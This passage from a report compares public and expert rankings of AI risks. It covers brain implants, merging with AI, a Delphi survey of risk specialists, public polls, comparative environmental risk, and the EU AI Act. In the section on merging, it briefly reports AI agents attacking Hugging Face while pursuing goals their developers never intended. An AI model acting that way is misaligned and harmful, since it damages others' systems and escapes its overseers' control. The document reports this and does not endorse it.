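The most comparable survey questions in the two countries concern moving a mind into a machine. In Dubai, 35 percent supported transferring consciousness to an avatar to achieve immortality, 35 percent opposed it and 30 percent were neutral. In the 2023 AIMS results, 59 percent of Americans opposed uploading human minds to computers. The 24-point gap in opposition may come partly from the neutral option in the Dubai survey. Excluding neutral answers raises opposition in Dubai to 50 percent. If the American figure also excludes people with no opinion, as AIMS percentages usually do, the gap is 9 points.

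Culture and the promise of immortality may each explain some of the remaining difference. The Dubai survey doesn't show that people there would welcome brain chips. Researchers could find out by asking people in both countries the same questions about an implant and an avatar that do the same thing.

### What specialists assess

Specialists on brain implants mostly publish reviews, trial results and legal analyses, so there are few expert risk ratings to compare with the public's answers. Surgeons and engineers study injuries and device failures, while lawyers and ethicists study what an implant could reveal about its user and how it could change them.

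#### Surgery and devices

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviews implants that penetrate the brain, rest on its surface or sit inside one of its blood vessels. The reported problems include neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, side effects of stimulation, and changes in the devices and their materials. Patients can also lose abilities they have come to depend on. If Harrell's implant failed, he could lose his main way of speaking and perhaps his job.

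Tu concludes that none of these designs should be treated as generally safe, partly because the studies are small, some count the same patients as others, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. Small studies can miss serious risks. If none of 30 patients in a trial has a stroke, a common rule of thumb is that the true risk could still be as high as about 3/30, or 10 percent. A paralyzed patient might accept that uncertainty, but it would not be worth it for a healthy person who wants to think faster.

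The public's caution about safety fits this evidence well. Eighty-three percent of Americans wanted regulators to test enhancement chips to a higher standard than medical devices. The expectation that chips would often cause unwanted changes to the brain is harder to check because there is no group of healthy users to study.

#### Neural data

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University reported that they could decode some of the inner speech of people with speech implants, which means an implant can pick up words a person did not mean to say. They also tested a safeguard, much like the off switch that Americans told Pew they wanted, in which the system decodes nothing until the user thinks of a password.

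Most people are more likely to give up neural data through a brain-wave headband for meditation or games than through an implant. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain, reviewed the policies of 30 companies that sell such products and found that 29 appeared to have broad access to users' neural data. These devices read far less than an implant, but they can pick up signs of attention or sleepiness that an employer or advertiser might want.

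#### Long-term effects on agency

An implant could also affect agency, a person's sense that their thoughts and actions are their own. The language model in a speech implant may produce a plausible sentence that differs slightly from what the user meant. Harrell can check the words on a screen, but a faster system might play a sentence aloud before its user had time to object.

Devices that stimulate the brain raise a more direct concern, that they might change a patient's personality. Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in more than 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease, and some patients have become impulsive or felt unlike themselves. Frederic Gilbert, an ethicist who studies people with implants, has argued that claims of personality change rest on little first-hand evidence. Parkinson's and the drugs used to treat it can also change behavior.

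One of Gilbert's interviewees, Rita Leggett, had the opposite experience. Her implant warned her of epileptic seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When its manufacturer ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant, and she grieved for it. Losing the implant hurt her sense of identity, whereas many people fear that getting one would threaten theirs. A guarantee of long-term support might have helped her, but an off switch would not have.

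### UNESCO's recommendation and laws on neural data

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which a group of 24 experts helped draft. It advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. It also calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on national laws.

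Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that a former senator's headset had collected. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and other states have followed.

These laws have gaps. Colorado's covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's excludes information that a company infers from other sources, such as a guess about someone's mood based on their typing. Privacy laws also mainly govern how companies handle data, while Americans told Pew they expected hackers to steal it. Since 2023, US medical device makers have had to show regulators how they will protect connected devices against attack.

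Americans disagree about how much the government should regulate brain chips. Half told Pew they were more concerned that it would regulate them too little, and 47 percent that it would regulate them too much. Including people who lean towards each party, 64 percent of Democrats were more concerned about too little regulation, while 62 percent of Republicans were more concerned about too much. Sixty-five percent of Americans thought people who get the chips should have a major role in setting standards for them, and 64 percent thought their doctors should, compared with 44 percent for federal agencies.

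### Merging to keep pace with AI

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has long argued that AI will leave people behind unless they can communicate with computers much faster. The goal, as quoted by Gizmodo, is a "high bandwidth interface with the brain" that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that a merger with AI was probably the best outcome for humanity, because two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces.

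The argument has some force, since people already think with the help of phones and search engines, and an implant could make that help faster and more private. If AI became far more capable than unaided humans, enhanced humans might be better able to understand and oversee it. The AI researchers in the German survey also saw much more benefit than the public did in AI that becomes part of the human body.

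One reply is that people may be limited by how fast they think rather than by the connection. The Caltech scientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second. Harrell's implant produces 56 words a minute, or about 6 characters per second counting spaces. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the implant sends about 6 bits per second. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, even a perfect implant would let a healthy person communicate only about as fast as they can already talk. Supporters of merging with AI could answer that thoughts contain more than people can put into words, but nobody has shown that an implant can extract the rest.

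Even with a much better connection, the human part of the merger would still be slow. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and an AI takes a thousandth of a second per step, but a person needs one second to approve each one. The AI alone would finish in a second, while the pair would need about 17 minutes. A company competing with faster rivals would be tempted to stop requiring the person's approval, and the merged human would then have little influence over the result.

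Merger also wouldn't solve the problem of AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face from servers that OpenAI could shut down. Giving a system like that access to people's brains could make it more dangerous, and people who depended on it might be reluctant to switch it off. Merging would be safe only after developers had made AI trustworthy, and by then people would have less reason to merge for protection.

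Merging with AI could also bring the competition and inequality that many Americans expect from brain chips. If only some people could afford it, Altman's conflict between two species might become one between enhanced and unenhanced humans. People who didn't want an implant might feel they had to get one to keep up.

Pew's closest question to merging with AI was about implants that would let people search the internet by thought. Forty-two percent opposed them, 25 percent favored them and 31 percent were unsure. The unsure group may be waiting to see what such a device can do and how safe it is. Even the most advanced companies are only beginning pivotal trials, and those are for patients. An implant that could help healthy people keep up with AI would take much longer to develop and test, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

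## What experts rank first and what the public ranks first

In late 2025, one team of researchers asked experts to rate 24 risks from AI, and a separate survey asked Americans to rate 16. Neither list included merging with AI, although most Americans think brain chips would be bad for society. A ranking covers only the risks on its list, so these two can't show how worries about merging with AI compare with the rest.

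### How 272 specialists compared 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous explanations. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements caused by misreading them. The method can still produce a wrong answer, because experts who share a mistaken assumption can reinforce it in one another.

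The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk to qualify, so "expert" here means a specialist in what can go wrong with AI. About 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at leading AI companies. Some volunteered through a public form, and the researchers acknowledge that volunteers for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

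Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI's lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. Level 3 ("substantial") could mean up to 99 deaths, level 4 ("severe") up to a million, and level 5 ("catastrophic") more than a million.

Suppose an expert puts 10 points on level 1, 20 on level 2, 30 on level 3, 25 on level 4 and 15 on level 5. The average severity is

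(10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5) / 100 = 3.15.

Another expert who puts 85 points on level 3 and 15 on level 4 also has an average of 3.15, but sees no chance of a catastrophe. Averaging gives every step between levels equal weight, although a catastrophe could kill ten thousand times as many people as a substantial harm.

In a separate question, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. The table shows every risk that made the top five on either measure.

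| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts who chose it as a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | outside top five |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | outside top five |
| Disinformation and influence | outside top five | – | 22.1% |
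| Loss of consensus reality | outside top five | – | 21.6% |

Only three risks made the top five on both measures. The biggest difference Saeri and colleagues report is for overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked 8th as a concern but 20th in severity. The severity scale may partly explain this, because its ten kinds of harm include deaths, financial losses and privacy breaches but not loneliness or damaged relationships.

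The top five severity scores are also close, with 0.05 points between first and fifth. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more. They gave AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than their figure for false information, though they rated false information as more severe on average.

The experts didn't agree on a single top concern. Just over a quarter of them chose the leading risk, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if each had picked three of the 24 risks at random. They weren't simply choosing their own subjects. Sixty percent claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, which didn't make the top five, while 31 percent claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

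The experts also considered a future in which governments and organizations take practical, cost-effective steps to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics then fell to 7 percent, but their estimates for five other risks stayed above 10 percent. Two of these, environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment", had not been in the top five for severity.

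The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organizations are to each risk, and how responsible each is for dealing with it. For nearly every risk, they considered AI users and members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable, but at most moderately responsible. They placed most of the responsibility on companies that develop general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. For example, a woman whose bank uses AI to refuse her a loan is harmed by the system but can't inspect or correct it.

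### Misuse and concentration of power

The experts' two most common concerns are more about the people who control AI than about what AI might do by itself. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example by writing malicious software more cheaply or developing a biological weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities that make this possible, whether a criminal uses them, an AI system misuses them or something goes wrong by accident. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either.

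Financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe, so an expert could expect cyberattacks to cause one without expecting many deaths. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

The argument about power starts with the cost of computing. The companies with the most computing power can train the best models, earn the most from them and buy more computing power. They can also use their money to influence the governments that regulate them. Saeri and colleagues cite another argument, that ordinary people have power partly because economies and governments need their work and consent. If AI could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, for example, a government would have less to fear from a strike.

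Measures against criminal misuse of AI can concentrate power, and measures against concentrated power can make misuse easier. Criminals have a harder time getting the most capable models if only a few companies control them, but those companies become more powerful. Letting anyone download the models spreads power more widely, but also gives more people the ability to misuse them.

### Three ways of asking the public

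*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, AI used for authoritarian control, job loss, and concentration of power. The top three scored clearly higher than the bottom twelve, but many neighboring concerns had scores too close to separate.

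People who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others too. A single factor, roughly a person's overall level of concern, accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. All the concerns except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned", so a low rank on this list doesn't mean that people dismiss a danger.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans that same month. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything very important.

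Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about human extinction came last. The researchers, some of whom work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, were testing which messages move people to act, not how large people think each risk is. A person could think a biological attack is the worst danger on the list and still doubt that signing a petition would prevent one.

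The rankings also depend on which themes each study included. Misinformation ranked first in the Clearer Thinking survey but wasn't one of the six themes in the message test. Children's safety ranked second in the message test but wasn't on the Clearer Thinking list. Neither study can therefore show which danger Americans would put first if they could choose from both lists.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some about present harms such as biased decisions, and some about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing the present harms than the existential ones, and more likely to cause them within ten years.

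But when asked how significant each danger would be if it happened, they rated the present and existential risks about the same. That is hard to take literally, since one of these outcomes could end humanity. The German public similarly rated the destruction of humanity about as badly as AI that decides on hiring. Some participants may have had trouble imagining an event they thought would never happen. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people worry much more about present risks, but in this study the difference came from how likely they thought the risks were, not how significant.

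The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about extinction, but the larger third experiment found no such effect. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether institutions get distracted. A government with a fixed research budget may have to choose which of the two dangers to fund research on, even if voters can worry about both.

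In all three studies, extinction or superintelligence ranked low compared with other dangers. This is compatible with the 2026 polls in which most Americans were concerned about human survival, because respondents to those polls didn't have to choose between AI's dangers.

### Matching the two lists

The table matches 11 of the public's 16 concerns with the closest of the experts' 24 risks. The expert positions come from the Delphi study and the public ranks from the Clearer Thinking survey.

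| Public rank | Public concern | Nearest expert risk | Position among experts | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | Disinformation and influence; loss of consensus reality | 3rd and joint 4th concern | Good, but split in two |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Fraud and scams | Outside both top fives | Good |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Disinformation and influence, which includes surveillance | 3rd concern | Partial |
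| 4 | Loss of jobs | Inequality and unemployment | Outside both top fives | Partial |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Power centralization | 2nd concern, 4th in severity | Good |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Weapons and cyberattacks | 1st concern, joint 1st in severity | Partial |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | Loss of human agency | Outside both top fives | Good |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Discrimination | Outside both top fives | Good |
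| 13 | Superintelligence | AI pursuing its own goals | Outside both top fives | Partial |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Overreliance and unsafe use | 8th concern, 20th in severity | Partial |
| 16 | AI suffering | AI welfare | Rated low, but not comparable | Poor |

The public and the experts agree most clearly on concentration of power, which both ranked near the top under similar definitions. The clearest disagreement is over scams, which the public ranked second, perhaps because many people have received a fake message from a bank, while the experts were looking for harms that could reach millions of people.

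The two groups are closer on misinformation than their rankings make them appear. The public rated one broad item that included deepfakes, fabricated text and armies of bots, while the experts had separate categories for deliberate disinformation and for the loss of a shared reality. If no expert chose both, 22.1 + 21.6 = 43.7 percent chose at least one. If the choices overlapped as much as chance would predict, the share would be about 39 percent, still well above the 26.8 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. A single misinformation category might therefore have come first among the experts too. But a category combining weapons and cyberattacks with dangerous capabilities could have come first instead, so the experts' top choice depends partly on how researchers divide up the list.

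The public's list leaves out several of the experts' risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, competition between AI developers, failures of governance and environmental harm. Travis M. notes that concern about data centers' use of energy and water became more prominent during the survey. The public ranked AI's ideological bias 8th, but no expert category fits it well. The experts' fraud category also includes cheating in education, so it covers both the public's 2nd concern and its 12th, people secretly using AI.

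AI suffering appears on both lists, but its two rankings can't be compared. The experts had to rate it on a scale designed for harm to people and institutions, and several said their answers reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the experts' low ratings as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant.

Public and expert views on merging with AI can't be compared, because none of the definitions of the experts' 24 risk categories mentions implants or joining people to machines. The categories came from a review of 74 earlier lists containing 1,725 risks. The closest category, loss of human agency, is about people handing decisions to AI. Nobody asked the experts about merging with AI, so the omission doesn't mean they consider it safe.

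### AI researchers are not all risk specialists

The Delphi experts studied AI's dangers for a living, unlike most people who build AI or do research with it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. About three quarters worked at universities or research organizations. Only about 5 percent of those invited completed the survey, so researchers with a strong interest in AI's social effects may be overrepresented.

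When these researchers chose AI's negative effects from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in a 2023 government survey. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. They disagreed much more about benefits. Thirty-six percent of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers.

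The survey also asked researchers to say, in their own words, what worried them most about AI. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Fewer named concentration of power (3.9) or existential risk (3.4). O'Donovan and colleagues see the existential risk figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate.

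That conclusion depends on how they sorted the answers. They counted existential risk separately from worries about controlling AI (4.0 percent of researchers), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0) and people losing agency or meaning (1.0). Together these make up to 10.4 percent, almost as many as named malicious use. Adding complaints about technology companies (2.1) and the profit motive (3.2) to concentration of power gives up to 9.2 percent. The true totals may be lower because one answer could count in several categories. Combining the misuse categories in the same way would still put misuse first, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

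Among the researchers, 8 percent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of men. Researchers who thought that AI matching humans at most tasks was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or control (5 percent versus 1 percent). Most of the researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which could make power less concentrated but also make misuse harder to prevent. A panel of security specialists might well have answered differently.

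### Jobs and the speed of progress

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences on subjects from technical research to business and ethics.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
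| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The public was much more worried than experts were about jobs and relationships, but no more worried about bias or inaccurate information. A general dislike of AI or a habit of giving high ratings therefore can't fully explain the gap.

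In some occupations, the public expected no greater job losses than experts did. About three quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, but experts were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer for truck drivers. The experts may have known more about driverless vehicles, or thought less about the parts of the job that driving software can't do, such as securing a load.

Personal interests may explain some of the difference. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. A machine-learning engineer and a call-center worker could make the same forecast for the national economy and still have very different reasons to worry. The question about job loss measured concern, so their answers could differ without either person being wrong.

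Pew's experts also disagreed with one another. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States, compared with 36 percent of the women. If half the sample had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50 percent instead of 56. That is still far above the public's 17 percent, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the gap. Views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

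The Delphi specialists took unemployment more seriously than Pew's experts seem to. They gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent one. Only the 66 specialists who claimed expertise in the subject rated this risk, and they may have been more worried about it than the other specialists. The category also included inequality and poor working conditions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

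Forecasts of AI progress make the gap on jobs more puzzling. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions about AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that, across 68 forecasts, the experts expected much faster progress than the public did. Most of the public members had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research, so people who pay less attention to AI may have different expectations.

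How fast AI will progress and how many jobs it will eliminate are separate forecasts. An expert could expect AI to handle most office tasks within ten years and also expect companies to find new work for people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 401 members of the public and three specialist groups: 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, not about how quickly such AI would arrive. Knowing how to build AI is therefore only part of what a researcher needs to know to predict unemployment.

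The public's forecasts also don't contradict the polls in which most Americans said AI was moving too fast, because people can expect slower progress than experts do and still want it to be slower. The panel continues to collect forecasts, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Over time, results like these should show which group predicted progress better.

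### Dangers that most people never see

If the public underestimates how fast AI is improving, it may also underestimate abilities it never encounters. Millions of people have seen a deepfake or received a scam message, but very few have watched an AI find a flaw in a power company's software or explain how to make a virus more dangerous. Developers try to block such requests, and evidence of these abilities appears mostly in technical reports.

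The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain why searches for information about AI rose after news of a teenager's suicide. It could also make people underrate dangers that have no familiar example. Many people may not notice AI even when they use it. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew said nearly 80 percent of experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27 percent of Americans thought so.

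Visibility explains only part of the public's ranking. Misinformation and scams, which people see often, came near the top. But low-quality AI content, which almost everyone online has seen, came 14th out of 16 in the Clearer Thinking survey, and people passing off AI work as their own came 12th. Autonomous weapons came 6th and authoritarian control 3rd, though few Americans have experienced either. People can picture dangers they have never seen. Yam said that many of Pew's respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when they described AI's risks.

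The public appears to worry about cyberattacks. Cybercrime was among the top three harms for both the British public and AI researchers, and the German public rated criminal misuse as the greatest risk. But people may have taken "cybercrime" to mean stolen passwords rather than attacks on hospitals, so they could still underrate the attacks that worry specialists.

There is less evidence on biological weapons. In the message test, weapons of mass destruction came third of six themes, ahead of inequality and mental health, which affect most people much more directly. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security may have raised the score. Many people no doubt also took the theme to include nuclear weapons, which people have feared for decades.

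If people underrated dangers because they knew too little, more information should raise their concern. The half of Clearer Thinking participants who read a longer description of each danger, with examples, were on average 0.14 points more concerned on the five-point scale, but that difference could easily be chance. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of what AI could do by about twice as much. The Clearer Thinking sample was probably too small to rule out an effect of that size. Neither study gave people information about AI's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

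The evidence better fits a narrower version of the idea, that people rarely think of these dangers until someone mentions them. When Pew asked Americans to describe AI's main risks in their own words, the most common themes were the erosion of human abilities and loss of control. AI researchers answering a similar question most often named malicious use. Britons were also less likely to name AI as a cause of extinction when they had to think of causes themselves than when they chose from a list. Differences in question wording and in how the answers were sorted could explain part of this.

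Researchers could directly test whether lack of exposure explains the gap by asking the public and security specialists the same questions about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, after showing a random half of each group what current models can do. Lack of exposure would be a good explanation if the public's ratings rose towards the specialists' and the specialists' own ratings hardly changed. Answers about cyberattacks would now differ from those in 2025, because the attack on Hugging Face has since given the public a prominent example.

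## How far law should follow public fear of AI

Environmental regulators had to choose between public fears and expert rankings long before AI regulators did. In 1986 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of its professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. According to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*, they considered cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and "welfare effects" such as haze and the harm acid rain does to statues. They reported in *Unfinished Business* (1987) that the EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks".

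The Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #16* reports that polls at the time showed high concern about chemical waste, water pollution and accidents at chemical plants, but low concern about indoor air pollution and global warming. The EPA's professionals thought the last two were relatively high risks. Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* adds that the biggest risks were generally not budget priorities, and that some weren't explicitly part of the agency's legal duties. No government agency had produced a report like the EPA's before. Davies, in *Comparing Environmental Risks*, recalls that someone suggested giving the report to Congress in a plain brown wrapper, with no sign of who had written it.

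The professionals' early worry about global warming is a good argument for listening to experts. But the professionals estimated only the risk that remained under existing regulation, and acknowledged that the EPA's work might have kept some problems small. A low ranking for chemical plants therefore didn't prove that the agency was wasting money on them. Similarly, if few people have used chatbots to make biological weapons, one reason may be that developers block such requests.

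The professionals also didn't consider whether people had chosen a risk or whether it was fairly distributed. A leaking waste dump might add very few cancers to the national total and still cause most of the cancers on one street. Public fear was only one reason the EPA's priorities differed from its risk estimates. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blames detailed instructions in federal laws, the agency's bureaucratic habits and poor data.

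### The dispute over expert authority

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued that public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, which regulators apply so strictly that they spend large sums on tiny risks. One of his examples was a polluted site in New Hampshire, where a company fought in court over a final stage of cleaning that would cost about $9.3 million. Even without it, a child could safely have eaten a little soil there on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there.

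Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to move money to where it would save the most lives. His best argument is that spending driven by fear also harms people, because money spent cleaning up a polluted swamp can't pay for vaccines or safer roads.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for distrusting public fear because people pay little attention to how likely an outcome is when it is vivid, a tendency he calls probability neglect. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. He wants governments to correct such errors and weigh costs against benefits, while still respecting what people value.

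Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study of thirty hazards, replied that experts make value judgments when they choose what to count. In *Trust, Emotion, Sex, Politics, and Science* (1999), he pointed out that between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in US coal mines fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. An energy official could reasonably use the first figure and a miners' union the second. Slovic argued that lay people consider consent, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, which a count of deaths leaves out.

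However, dread can also rest on a false belief, such as an overestimate of how many people a reactor accident would kill. A regulator can't assume that a high risk rating reflects a person's values without knowing what that person believes would happen.

Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues doubted that such checks would settle much. *Fear of Democracy* (2006), their review of Sunstein's book, argued that people tend to accept the facts that suit their values. Kahan and colleagues later surveyed more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which few knew much about, and gave some of them a short, balanced description of it. People with different values had similar views on its risks and benefits if they hadn't read the description. Among those who had, people who favored markets and traditional authority mostly saw benefits, while people who favored equality and collective action mostly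 saw risks. If disputes about AI work like this, a panel of experts could impose its own values while appearing to settle only facts.

Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that this makes values one more source of error. Whether a chemical causes cancer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of markets. This is a good reply where the evidence is strong, as it is on whether Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. It helps much less with human extinction, on which experts' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds. Breyer's proposal has a similar problem. His civil servants would need to estimate how many lives a million dollars would save in each use of AI, which nobody can yet do for brain implants or AI companions. Even with a good estimate, they would still have to decide whether a machine should be allowed to choose who dies.

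### What the European Union restricts

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Its first bans, which took effect in February 2025, cover eight practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behavior, collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. Some other systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps a judge interpret the law, are legal but classed as "high-risk". Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

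The table compares some of these rules with risk scores from Brauner and colleagues' German survey, which used a scale from -100 to +100. The rules match the survey's scenarios only loosely, since the scenarios were much broader than the legal categories.

| Scenario in the survey | Rule in the AI Act | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes and empathizes with emotions | Bans emotion recognition at work and in schools; high-risk elsewhere | 29.1 | -1.0 |
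| Supervises behavior in public | Bans live face recognition by police, with exceptions | 45.8 | 61.5 |
| Administers justice | High-risk | 64.6 | 39.5 |
| Decides on hiring and dismissal | High-risk | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| Drives automobiles | Mostly leaves it to vehicle safety law | 36.1 | -11.1 |
| Becomes part of the human body | No rule of its own; medical implants usually high-risk | 48.8 | 26.4 |
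| Determines warfare | Excludes military use | 66.4 | 72.0 |

The Act's rules don't match either group's scores. Both groups scored warfare highest, yet the Act doesn't cover it because member states kept control of defense. Like the EPA's budget, the Act partly reflects limits on legal authority.

Lawmakers justified the ban on emotion recognition partly by the technology's weak scientific basis and partly by employees' and pupils' limited power to refuse it. The second reason would still apply even if the technology worked.

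The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it doesn't stop an employer from using software that guesses a worker's mood from the words in her emails. It also exempts systems used for medical or safety purposes. A call center may still use software to detect anger in a customer's voice, although the system counts as high-risk.

#### General-purpose models

The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, contained little about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The EU then "scrambled" to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also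 test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code published in 2025 explains how developers can comply. It names four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are close to the top concerns of the risk specialists Saeri and colleagues surveyed, and further from the scams and job losses that Americans ranked highly. But the four don't include concentration of power, which both groups ranked near the top.

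#### The 2026 postponement

In July 2026, the EU delayed the high-risk rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for uses such as hiring, education and justice were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images of people.

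The European Commission had justified the delay mainly on the practical ground that the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply in the meantime. Still, the rules for AI that decides on hiring were delayed even though the German public and the AI researchers rated it almost equally risky.

### Three proposals before the US Congress

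Members of Congress have concentrated on the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

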